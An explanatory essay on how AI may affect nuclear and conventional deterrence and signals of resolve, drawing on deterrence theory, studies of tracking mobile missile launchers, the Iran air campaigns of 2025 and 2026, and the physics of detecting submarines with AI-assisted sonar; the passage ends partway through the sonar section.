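# Does AI stabilise or destabilise nuclear and conventional deterrence, and how does it change signals of resolve?

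## What are deterrence, stability and resolve, and where does AI come in?

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or bring unacceptable harm. States deter with nuclear weapons and with conventional armies, fleets and air defences. Artificial intelligence (AI) may change what armed forces can do to one another, through software that searches satellite images, flags incoming missiles or steers drones. It may also change what governments believe about one another's willingness to fight, which matters because a threat deters only those who believe it. Much of the vocabulary for both subjects comes from the early Cold War, and a good part of it from the American economist Thomas Schelling.

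### Threats that prevent and threats that compel

In deterrence by denial, an attacker holds back because it expects to lose on the battlefield, for example because the defender has dug in, laid mines and stocked enough missiles to stop an advance. In deterrence by punishment, the attacker may expect to win but holds back because the defender can destroy its cities in return. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) traces both terms to 1960 and quotes the original account of denial, a capability to "deny the other party any gains from the move". *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, credits the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment, since no state has a dependable defence against a large missile attack. Conventional deterrence, which uses non-nuclear forces, relies more on denial.

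Deterrence uses threats to preserve an existing state of affairs, for example to keep troops from crossing a border. Schelling introduced the word "compellence" in 1966 for threats that aim to change one, such as a threat that makes troops withdraw after they have crossed, as the nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) recounts. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, adds that deterrence has failed once fighting starts, whereas compellence allows some limited use of force. This distinction is a Western one. Russian strategists, according to Dima Adamsky, whom Lonergan cites, treat deterrence as a continuum that runs through both peace and war. Either kind of threat must also come with a promise not to punish an opponent that complies, because an opponent that expects punishment whatever it does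 has no reason to comply.

### Why the weapons have to survive

Deterrence by punishment requires weapons that can survive a first strike. A counterforce strike attacks an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system to prevent or limit retaliation. Suppose the target has 200 warheads and the strike destroys 95 per cent of them. The remaining ten could hit ten cities, and that damage would outweigh anything the attacker could hope to gain. A first strike is therefore self-defeating against a force that reliably keeps that many warheads, even if the strike destroys most of the others.

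These remaining weapons are the second-strike force. They are mainly missile submarines, which hide in the ocean, and mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and can drive away before an attack arrives. According to James Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), every nuclear-armed state then had at least one of the two, and such forces did more than any treaty to keep the Cold War balance stable.

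When weapons are vulnerable, each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) discusses this problem in a chapter titled "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". State A worries that B could destroy its missiles, so A has a reason to fire them while it still can. B knows this, which gives it a reason to fire sooner. Neither wants a war, but each may conclude that waiting is more dangerous. Acton stresses that Schelling never claimed wars usually begin this way. The danger arises when relations are already close to breaking down for some other reason.

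No state has yet used nuclear weapons out of this fear, but governments have acted on it in smaller ways, and Acton collects the cases. In October 1969, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he expected a Soviet nuclear attack at any moment. When two Soviet missile submarines came unusually near the American East Coast in August 1978, Washington put five Strategic Air Command bases on higher alert, then dispersed their aircraft. Early in 1962 Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Such moves protect the weapons, but they alarm the other side, and dispersal can raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

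### Stability in a narrow and a broad sense

People who ask whether a technology is "destabilising" often mean different things. In the narrow sense, strategic stability means that no nuclear state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. In the broad sense, it means that nuclear states do not fight one another at all. Acton takes these definitions from a list by the American arms-control negotiator Edward Warner. The third and broadest definition on that list, a peaceful and harmonious world, is of little use for judging weapons.

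The broad and narrow senses of stability can conflict, as they did when American strategists debated during the Cold War whether the United States should be able to destroy enough Soviet missiles to survive a nuclear war relatively unscathed. Supporters argued that this ability would make the Soviet Union less inclined to invade Western Europe. If they were right, the American missiles that provided it were stabilising in the broad sense, because they made war of any kind less likely. But they were destabilising in the narrow sense, because Soviet leaders who feared losing their own weapons had more reason to fire early. Supporters knew this, and accepted what they believed was a small rise in the risk of an early Soviet launch in exchange for a larger fall in the risk of war overall. The same argument applies to an AI system that tracks mobile launchers.

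Elbridge Colby, who edited the volume containing Acton's chapter, argued at a discussion summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) that a policy fixed on reducing nuclear use can weaken the deterrence of major conventional war. This worry is known as the stability-instability paradox. Two states that both feel safe from a disarming strike may feel free to hurt each other by lesser means. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Acton quotes, warned that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence". The introduction to a 2026 journal roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, offers the war in Ukraine as a possible example, since Russia invaded and Western states sent Ukraine advanced weapons, but both sides stayed below the nuclear threshold.

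Acton prefers to use "strategic stability" narrowly, to mean the absence of pressure to strike first rather than peace in general, because the two problems have different remedies. Better-hidden weapons, tougher command links and more reliable warning reduce the fear of a first strike. They don't help a weak state that relies on nuclear threats to deter invasion. That state needs a better conventional balance. Using one term for both problems would hide any trade-off between them. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the narrow meaning.

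He also faults the Cold War models of stability for leaving out misperception, bad advice and panic. Analysts built their calculations on missile accuracy and the hardness of silos because they could measure those. Non-nuclear weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. Precise conventional missiles might destroy launchers on the ground while missile defences intercept whatever the surviving launchers fire, and an opponent who believes this will be afraid whether or not it is technically feasible.

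### Resolve, and how states try to show it

A survivable arsenal enables a state to retaliate but doesn't guarantee that it would. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The United States had the same capability in both cases, but its resolve differed, and so did its credibility. Resolve is a state's willingness to bear the costs and risks of fighting over a given issue, and credibility is the degree to which the target of a threat believes it would be carried out. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist in a Joseph Conrad novel who walks past the London police with explosives in his coat and one hand on the detonator. The chemist explains that the explosives protect him only because people believe he would use them.

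Opponents cannot observe resolve directly, and a state that lacks it has reason to pretend otherwise, so words alone are weak evidence. States usually address this problem with a costly signal, an act that reveals resolve because it involves losses or risks that a less resolved state would not accept. Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*.

A state sinks costs when it pays for a signal in advance and cannot recover the money, whatever happens next. Moving troops is the standard example. The expense is informative only because a government that cared less would not have spent the money. It does not make fighting any more attractive compared with giving way.

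A state ties its hands when it makes a commitment that will hurt it if it later backs down, but not if nobody challenges it. A leader who publicly promises to defend an ally creates what Fearon calls audience costs, since voters at home may punish the leader for backing down. Geography can also tie a state's hands. Chiang Kai-shek stationed many of his best troops on Quemoy, an island they could hardly have left under fire. In Schelling's account, this left him no choice but to fight for the island.

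Real signals mix sunk costs and tied hands. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) uses a formal model to show that mobilising an army costs money at once and also improves the odds of winning, which makes backing down less appealing. A bluff can succeed in this model, unlike in models that treat the two kinds of cost separately. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later, which adds two more kinds. The sender incurs instalment costs in the future whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It incurs reducible costs at the outset but can recoup them by carrying out its threat. In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low.

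In brinkmanship, a leader raises a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls, and waits for the other side to back down. The leader might disperse missiles, for example, or send ships close to an opponent's. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". No sane leader would start a nuclear war over a minor stake, so a threat to start one deliberately is hard to believe. Brinkmanship is more believable because war could begin without either side deciding to fight.

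### What kind of AI, and where

The term "AI" has no fixed meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz (2026) uses it for tasks that people once believed required human intelligence, and notes that people tend to stop calling a program AI once it succeeds. For deterrence, the differences between kinds of software matter more than whether they are called AI.

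In rule-based automation, programmers write out conditions and responses. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system seems to have worked this way, although accounts of it conflict. If it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer, it reportedly passed launch authority to local commanders. In machine learning, programmers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts itself until it captures the patterns in them. Nobody writes the rule that distinguishes a missile launch from a harmless flash, and it may be impossible to read that rule afterwards. The result depends on the examples, and because there is no stock of recorded nuclear attacks, a learning system for nuclear warning would have to train largely on simulations. Language models are machine-learning systems that train on enormous amounts of text and produce text in reply. A staff officer can ask one to summarise reports, compare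 plans or play the enemy in an exercise. Language models can do far more tasks than a launch detector, but they can also make far more kinds of mistakes, including giving fluent answers that are false.

Militaries use these tools in four areas. The first is sensing and data fusion, in which algorithms search images, radar returns and underwater sound and combine them into one picture. If that picture were good enough to track launchers and submarines, it would directly affect whether a second-strike force survives.

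Then come warning and decision support, where software detects possible attacks or advises commanders. Faster detection could give leaders more time to think. It could also mislead them through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, quotes him and puts American nuclear command and control at more than 250 separate systems. (Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects nuclear attack and orders nuclear use.)

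The third place AI comes in is autonomous weapons, which are drones and other machines that can find and attack targets with little or no human direction. They mainly affect conventional war, which they may make faster and cheaper to wage.

The last is control of nuclear launch. Horowitz notes that the United States, Britain, France and China have all said they will keep AI out of key decisions on nuclear weapons. Russia has been more ambiguous, and is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that fits both this category and autonomous weapons.

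Lonergan divides the field slightly differently, treating cyber operations as a separate category and grouping nuclear command with weapons. Her broader argument is that "military AI" and "deterrence" each cover many different things, so there is no general answer to how one affects the other. She borrows Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity rather than a bomb. A state may use AI to deter various actions, or may want to deter rivals from developing or using AI in particular ways. Deterring a rival from building a future superintelligent system is hard, because nobody can say what it would look like or when the rival had crossed the line. Deterring a particular use of AI in a particular crisis looks more feasible.

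When AI serves as the means of deterrence, the same property can strengthen or weaken it. Autonomy can make a threat more believable, but an opponent may then doubt that anyone could call the machine off, and so doubt that complying would bring safety. Speed has the same drawback. Better prediction of an opponent's behaviour should help, provided the algorithm is reliable and its data unbiased. Lonergan offers these as propositions for others to test, but they are enough to discredit any unqualified claim that AI stabilises or destabilises deterrence.

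### How the debate grew

The literature is young. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technological change was making nuclear forces easier to target. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green published *A Stable Nuclear Future?* in 2019, and Horowitz still cites it on Perimeter and on a Soviet false alarm in 1983. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* in 2020.

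*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an article from about the same time, argued that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply and that the outcome would be "fundamentally destabilising", though it acknowledged that the discussion was largely speculative. Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, took nearly the opposite view. It argued that AI may help deception more than detection, acting as a "fog of war machine" that keeps weapons hidden and deterrence intact.

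By 2025, SIPRI and the Center for a New American Security had published new studies on the subject. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had also argued that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike, and that great powers should restrain one another by threatening "mutually assured AI malfunction". The 2026 roundtable focused more on psychology, and its contributors were generally pessimistic about the short to medium term. Horowitz, one of the contributors, argues that the risks a state will take with AI depend on its confidence in its own second-strike force. He concedes that militaries have done too little with AI in the nuclear domain for observation to settle the matter. He also notes, in a parenthesis, that how states signal with AI is still an open question.

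## Can AI find mobile missiles on land?

Mobile launchers protect nuclear missiles only while an attacker does not know where the launchers are. To destroy one, the attacker has to detect an object that might be a launcher, identify it, track it as it moves, pass its position to a weapon, and hit the launcher before it drives away. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain. AI can shorten some of the steps considerably, but others depend on where the sensors are and how fast the weapons fly.

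### Which steps AI speeds up

AI helps most with identification. Satellites and drones take far more pictures than people can examine, and image-recognition software can search them for vehicles of the right size and shape. AI can also combine reports from different sensors about the same object. For example, radar may show something large moving along a road at night, a photograph from that afternoon may show a covered lorry nearby, and an intercepted radio message may suggest that a missile crew is in the area. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects the gain to come from AI that directs many sensors at once, finds targets in their data and passes them to weapons. He argues that no single kind of sensor will deliver a breakthrough.

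Even good software raises false alarms, because other heavy vehicles far outnumber launchers. Suppose a region holds 100 launchers and 100,000 other heavy vehicles, and a program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will produce 99 correct detections and 1,000 false ones. Fusing data from a second sensor can remove many of these errors, but decoys built to fool several sensors reintroduce some.

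Tracking is harder to automate. Discoverer II, an American radar-satellite programme that Congress ended in 2000, would have predicted a vehicle's position from its last known speed. At each junction, the software would have placed a possible track on every road leading out. A machine-learning system might predict the route better because it could learn which roads crews prefer, but each junction would still add possible routes until the vehicle was seen again.

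Computers also speed up the transfer of target data to a weapon, and did so long before machine learning. A 1988 analysis for the US Air Force found that new procedures could cut the time to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes.

Software can find missiles only where sensors are collecting data. Ordinary cameras don't work through clouds or in darkness, and trees and buildings block radar. Better software also doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, which is about 14 minutes for a submarine-launched missile travelling 4,000 km.

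### How quickly a sighting goes stale

If a satellite loses sight of a launcher moving at 40 km/h in open country, where it can drive in any direction, the launcher could be anywhere within 6.7 km of its last position after ten minutes, an area of about 140 square km. After an hour, the radius is 40 km and the area about 5,000 square km, or 36 times as large, because the area grows with the square of the delay. The launcher can keep moving until the weapon fired at it lands, so the delay includes the weapon's flight time.

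There is less ground to search if launchers stay on roads. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 km of road per square km. At that density, the ten-minute circle contains about 24 km of road and the one-hour circle about 850 km. Li assumed a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within 2.875 km, so one warhead covers 5.75 km of road.

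A launcher driving at 40 km/h travels a little over 9 km during a missile's 14-minute flight. The attacker needs about eight warheads to cover every road the launcher might be on, or 16 if the road network is so dense that they must cover the whole area. On a poor road in hilly country, the launcher can travel at only 20 km/h, and two warheads are enough. Li assumed a Chinese force of 20 mobile missiles, which at 40 km/h would take 160 to 320 warheads to destroy. The United States had 1,632 such warheads on its submarines. Li concluded that moving would not save the launchers if the United States knew where all of them were when it fired.

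The result depends heavily on how old the last sighting is when the missiles leave. If it were 46 minutes old, the same arithmetic implies that destroying a single launcher would take roughly 150 warheads. One convincing decoy per launcher would double the total. A conventional weapon destroys a much smaller area than a nuclear warhead, so barraging the roads is hopeless, and the attacker needs to see the launcher almost until impact.

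Rough terrain narrows the search for mobile missiles because heavy launchers can't easily leave the road, but hills and forests also give them places to hide.

### The case against tracking from space

Radar satellites seem well suited to the search because radar works at night and through cloud. They can build a still image from echoes gathered along the orbit, or detect moving objects, because motion towards or away from the radar shifts the frequency of the echo. Li modelled a system of 21 satellites orbiting at 1,000 km, based on American plans. In the model, each satellite could watch a given point for about 13 minutes before another took over.

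Buildings and trees would interrupt the tracking of a launcher by radar satellites. If a launcher drives 3 m from a row of three-storey buildings, they hide it from any satellite on their side that is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also can't detect the launcher from above 70 degrees, where it looks almost straight down, so satellites on that side can detect it from less than a quarter of the range of angles. Trees on both sides of a road hide a launcher almost completely.

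A launcher can also disappear from radar by turning to move across the radar's line of sight, because it then produces almost no frequency shift. At 20 km/h, it can vanish for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 m. If this happens at a busy junction, the radar may be unable to distinguish the launcher from other vehicles when it reappears. Software that could recognise individual vehicles might help with this, but not when trees hide the launcher.

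Li's cheapest countermeasure is a box of flat panels around the launcher that deflect radar waves away from the satellite. If the panels cut the launcher's radar reflection from 10 square metres to 0.2, the attacker needs about 200 satellites instead of 21 for the same coverage.

Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear engineer, reached a similar conclusion with more elaborate models. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, he simulated different satellite constellations and then planned attacks on a stronger and a weaker opponent. Tracking launchers took 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and countermeasures that were cheap or already available could defeat it. Cheaper satellites would lower the cost, but the countermeasures could still work. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) extended the analysis to several remote sensors working together. MacDonald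 argued that other scholars implicitly assume missile forces are badly run, and that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep mobile missiles safe for now.

### The case that launchers are easier to find

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2014) think the sceptics have studied the wrong sensors. They point out in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that Li examined only radar satellites and left out intercepted communications, stealthy drones and ground sensors. The criticism of Li is fair, and it applies in part to MacDonald, whose subject is remote sensing.

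Their alternative to watching a launcher continuously is to learn its habits over years. Soviet launchers travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which might use radios. Satellites alone could locate a transmitter only to within an area several kilometres across. But if a crew regularly reported reaching a site with a particular code name, and photographs showed where that site was, an eavesdropper who could decode the next report would know the launcher's position.

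Long and Green describe several later improvements. The RQ-170, a stealthy American drone whose existence became public in 2009, can reportedly carry video cameras and radio receivers. Special forces can plant roadside sensors disguised as rocks, or hide tracking devices on vehicles. A system developed for the war in Iraq combines intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites in real time to locate whoever is transmitting. Machine learning is also suited to finding patterns in years of such data.

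How well any of this worked against Soviet missiles is still secret. In 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack movable targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Censors removed the history's two pages on the NSA's contribution. Long and Green infer "at least some success" from hints elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but it is little evidence of whether the United States could have found nearly all the launchers at once.

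The dispute is largely about how launcher crews behave. A crew that stays off the radio and varies its routes leaves little for anyone to learn, with or without AI. Long and Green reply that a government wants reliable contact with its nuclear weapons, and that couriers and landlines are slow and tie the launchers to particular places. The government could let crews fire on their own authority, but few governments would accept that risk. MacDonald is more confident that crews can hide while remaining under control.

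### From the Scud hunt to June 2025

For two decades, the standard evidence was the 1991 Gulf War. American-led forces flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers and could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

Long and Green consider the hunt for Iraq's Scuds a poor guide to a nuclear war. The Americans had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand. Iraqi crews used landlines and couriers, so there was little to intercept. The aircraft carried conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to the target than a nuclear warhead. Scuds weigh less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, and are easier to hide. They also threatened only Israel and Saudi Arabia, so American pilots took fewer risks than they would to stop a nuclear missile aimed at the United States. The lack of mapping and the use of conventional bombs seem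 the most important differences.

Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, Operation Rising Lion, began from a much stronger position. Israeli forces had been attacking Iran's best air defences since 2024, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025) describes the failure of those defences as more than a year in the making. Israel had also smuggled drones into the country. In the first hours of 13 June, about 200 fighter jets struck more than 100 targets, and Israeli strikes killed the head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force and the commander of its missile units. According to the institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, armed drones then stayed over western and central Iran around the clock and destroyed some launchers shortly before they could fire.

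*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that early in the 12-day war Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. It also notes that Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, while later ones contained only tens. This was a far better result than in 1991, but even by a later Israeli count, reported in JNS's *50% of Iranian missile launchers destroyed*, about half the launchers survived.

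### The 2026 campaign and its disputed counts

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026 until a ceasefire on 7 April. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times report from the first days of the war, describes how they found launchers. Crews prepared their missiles inside tunnels, which took an hour or more. They then drove out and fired in as little as ten minutes from a prepared site, or up to 30 minutes longer from a roadside. Drones waited over the tunnel entrances. If a crew got past the drones and fired, satellites detected the heat and passed the position to aircraft before the crew could pack up and hide. Some crews dispersed and hid in barns, in thickets or under bridges, but the lorries that resupplied them could give away their positions.

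Published counts of what this achieved differ enormously. Three Israeli figures from the first two weeks of the war appear in JNS's *Israeli Air Force demolished 300 Iranian missile launchers* (2026), Israel Hayom's *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (2026) and The Algemeiner's *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (2026). CNN obtained American and Israeli figures shortly before the ceasefire, which Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Two more figures, from May, appear in stories The Philadelphia Inquirer ran from the Washington Post, *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), and the New York Times, *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

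| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Israeli military (JNS) | 300 launchers "dismantled" | No split between destroyed and disabled |
| 6 March | Israeli military (Israel Hayom) | Over 60% "neutralized" | Some destroyed, others unusable |
| 11 March | Israeli military (The Algemeiner) | About 160 of 500 operational | Mobile and stationary launchers together |
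| Early April | Israeli military (Britzky and colleagues) | 20–25% operational | Excludes buried or inaccessible launchers |
| Early April | US intelligence (Britzky and colleagues) | About half intact | May include buried launchers |
| 7 May | US official (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | About 75% of prewar stock retained | Mobile launchers, after Iran had reopened most underground stores |
| 12 May | US intelligence (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | About 70% still fielded | Mobile launchers |

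The 75 per cent figure appeared in a story about a confidential CIA analysis, but the Post attributed it to an unnamed US official. News reports also gave different periods for another figure, about 200 launchers. Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran’s Ballistic Missile Launchers, The New York Times Reports* (2026) gave it as the total lost to Israeli strikes since June 2025, while Jewish News' *Half of Iran’s missile launchers destroyed in first 24 hours* (2026) gave it for the first day of the 2026 war.

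Burial explains much of the gap between the Israeli and American counts. The Pentagon had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy Iran's underground sites, partly because it was saving some for possible wars with China or North Korea. It often sealed the entrances instead, and American and Israeli aircraft attacked the bulldozers that Iran sent to clear them. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Achievements in Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) notes that keeping disabled launchers out of action required constant air superiority. The ceasefire ended the strikes, and by May Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities.

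Burial probably doesn't explain everything. According to This is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact*, Israel estimated that Iran had 470 launchers, and that Israeli forces had destroyed about 200 and neutralised another 80 by striking underground sites. Losing 200 of 470 would leave 57 per cent, well short of 70 or 75. The published figures don't show whether the American estimates start from a larger prewar total, Iran repaired or replaced launchers, or Israel overcounted.

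The campaign suppressed Iranian fire. Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) reports that Iran had planned to fire several barrages of dozens of missiles at Israel each day, but that the rate settled at about ten missiles a day. Some of that decline may have been deliberate. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the share of launchers destroyed had stalled at between 60 per cent and two-thirds by the second week. It also quotes the analyst Ankit Panda, who suggested that Iran was saving launchers and relying more on drones. By the end of the campaign, Israel and the United States had used about 36,000 munitions of all kinds against Iran.

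Long after the fighting, American intelligence was still unsure how many missiles Iran had left. In November 2026 it estimated between 1,500 and 2,500, not counting launchers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) calls this a low-confidence estimate. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst who specialised in Iran's military, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such work can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

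### How much of this was AI?

Neither the Financial Times nor the CNN account of the launcher hunt mentions AI. Software very likely helped to sort drone video and match it with other intelligence, but these accounts don't show how much it contributed. The roles of intelligence and air control are clearer. Israel knew where the tunnels were from years of intelligence work, and control of the air let its drones wait above them. The Israeli military told Israel National News that in 2026 it achieved air superiority within 24 hours, but it still lost dozens of drones over Iran.

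The two best opportunities to find a launcher came when it left a known tunnel and when it fired, and neither required searching the whole country. Two of CNN's sources said the Americans had trouble tracking Iranian crews that dispersed and kept moving. To help in a nuclear first strike, AI would have to track such crews before they fire, because detecting a launch is no help once the missile is on its way to a city.

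A nuclear attacker would have one advantage over the attackers in the Iranian campaigns. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher kilometres away, so a rough position might be enough. But the attacker would have minutes rather than weeks, and would need to hit nearly every launcher before any fired. Sealing a tunnel would delay retaliation but might not prevent it.

### China, Russia and North Korea

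North Korea is the closest match to Iran. Long and Green list both among the countries whose limited air defences might let stealthy drones follow launchers on patrol. Bracken thinks North Korea has been slow to recognise the danger, and that moving all its mobile missiles out of their bases in a crisis could provoke the attack it feared. Even with only a tenth of its launchers left after a hunt, though, North Korea might still be able to destroy a city.

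Russia and China have much stronger air defences and far more territory than Iran, so the armed drones that worked well for Israel there probably could not wait overhead. Long and Green suggest that stealthy drones might still slip into western or central China by avoiding the defended coast. That would allow some spying in peacetime, but would fall well short of Israel's control of the air over Iran.

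The sources also disagree about how freely China's launchers can move. Li estimated that the DF-31, a Chinese intercontinental missile, weighs about 56 tonnes with its launcher, just within the limit for standard roads. Long and Green write that the later DF-31A and its launcher weigh about as much as the Soviet SS-25, which they put at over 100 tons. If Long and Green are right, fewer roads and bridges could carry the DF-31A, which would make the search easier.

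CSIS argues that the June 2025 campaign should worry Beijing anyway. China's new missile silos are in fixed places that satellites have already photographed, so its ability to retaliate still depends heavily on mobile launchers. Many of these sit in garrisons in peacetime, where they are highly vulnerable, but they are much safer once they disperse. CSIS accepts that the United States could not count on air superiority over China, and calls the mission very difficult. Chinese strategists had already voiced growing concern about American non-nuclear weapons. In 2020, Bracken suggested that better AI-directed searching might be one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

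China's confidence could fall even if the tracking did not work. Li warned that if Washington claimed it could track mobile missiles continuously and Beijing believed it, China might start keeping nuclear warheads on missiles that it would otherwise move around unarmed. That would make accidents and unauthorised launches more likely.

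## Can AI find missile submarines at sea?

Most of the sensors that can find a mobile launcher can't find a missile submarine underwater. Seawater blocks radar almost at once and light within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much further, which makes it the most effective means of finding anything underwater, according to the engineer David Stupples. AI can help navies listen for submarines, but whether that would expose a missile submarine fleet depends on how much it helps and how much ocean the fleet has to hide in.

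### The arithmetic of listening

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It makes no sound of its own, so attack submarines, which hunt other vessels, rely on it to stay hidden. Engineers work out whether it will detect a target with the passive sonar equation:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Every term is in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB more means ten times the power. The source level (SL) is how loud the submarine is close up, and the transmission loss (TL) is how much of that sound is lost on the way to the listener. The noise level (NL) is how loud the background noise is. The array gain (AG) is the improvement from combining many microphones, which cancels some of the noise. The detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must stand out before the listener can report a submarine without too many false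 alarms. If the signal excess (SE) is above zero, detection is likely.

As an example with invented round numbers, if a submarine's source level is 120 dB, the noise is 60 dB, the array gain is 25 dB and the detection threshold is 5 dB, the sound can lose 80 dB on the way and still be detectable. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 log₁₀ r, where r is the distance in metres. A loss of 80 dB then corresponds to 10 km.

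Now suppose that AI lowers the threshold by 6 dB, so that the listener can detect a signal with a quarter of the power. Under spherical spreading, power falls with the square of distance, so the range doubles from 10 to 20 km. The area that one listener covers quadruples, from about 314 to 1,257 square km.

This is a large gain for one sensor, but the patrol areas are enormous. Stefanick (2025) estimates in *Undersea nuclear forces* that Russia's missile submarines probably patrol an area of about 3 million square km, and China's about the same. Covering 3 million square km would take about 9,500 fixed acoustic sensors with a range of 10 km, or about 2,400 with a range of 20 km, even if their coverage had no gaps or overlaps. American submarines have tens of millions of square km to patrol, so covering that area would take at least ten times as many sensors.

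Sound travels in more complicated ways in real oceans than in the example. Layers of different temperature bend it, the surface and seabed reflect it, and sediment absorbs it. In shallow water, sound spreads mostly sideways, so 6 dB can more than double the range unless absorption by the seabed offsets the gain. Local conditions can easily matter more than the software. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, sound loss can change by 20 to 30 dB with a small change of direction. In the deep South China Sea, background noise varies by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. Shipping has recently raised the noise in the Barents Sea, north of Russia and Norway, by about 10 dB a decade, which would more than cancel the gain in the example. According to *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), warming is also shortening detection ranges in most of the areas studied.

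### What AI changes, and what it can't

AI mainly helps by lowering the threshold for detecting a submarine's sound against the noise of the sea, though it changes neither the sound nor the noise. False alarms limit how far AI can lower it, as they do in the search for launchers. Software that searches a large area can make a million decisions an hour, so even an error rate of one in 100,000 gives ten false contacts every hour. A more sensitive setting catches fainter submarines but produces more false contacts, unless the software also gets better at telling submarines from ships, animals and waves.

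Neural networks, the machine-learning systems behind most recent AI, can find submarines better than older methods when they have enough suitable recordings to learn from. Stefanick finds that the most successful ones work alongside conventional signal processing and models of ocean physics. Published systems still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and nobody has thoroughly tested how well they work when the season or location changes.

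AI can also combine acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors (Breaking Defense, 2024). This helps with tracking, in which software links successive contacts into a track. But the software can also link false contacts into a track that may look just like a real one. Once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power.

Submarines have so far become quieter faster than the methods of listening for them have improved. Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines despite better signal processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

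### Echoes, magnetism and satellites

Active sonar emits a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect a silent submarine. Its range is still modest, with one type reaching 3.5 to 5 km in the Yellow Sea, between China and Korea, depending on the season and depth. A submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect it, and can then steer clear. Navies partly avoid this problem by separating the transmitter from the receivers, which stay silent and hard to find. AI can help match the echoes that different receivers pick up. A navy can use these systems fairly freely in its own waters, but in enemy waters its first pulse reveals its presence.

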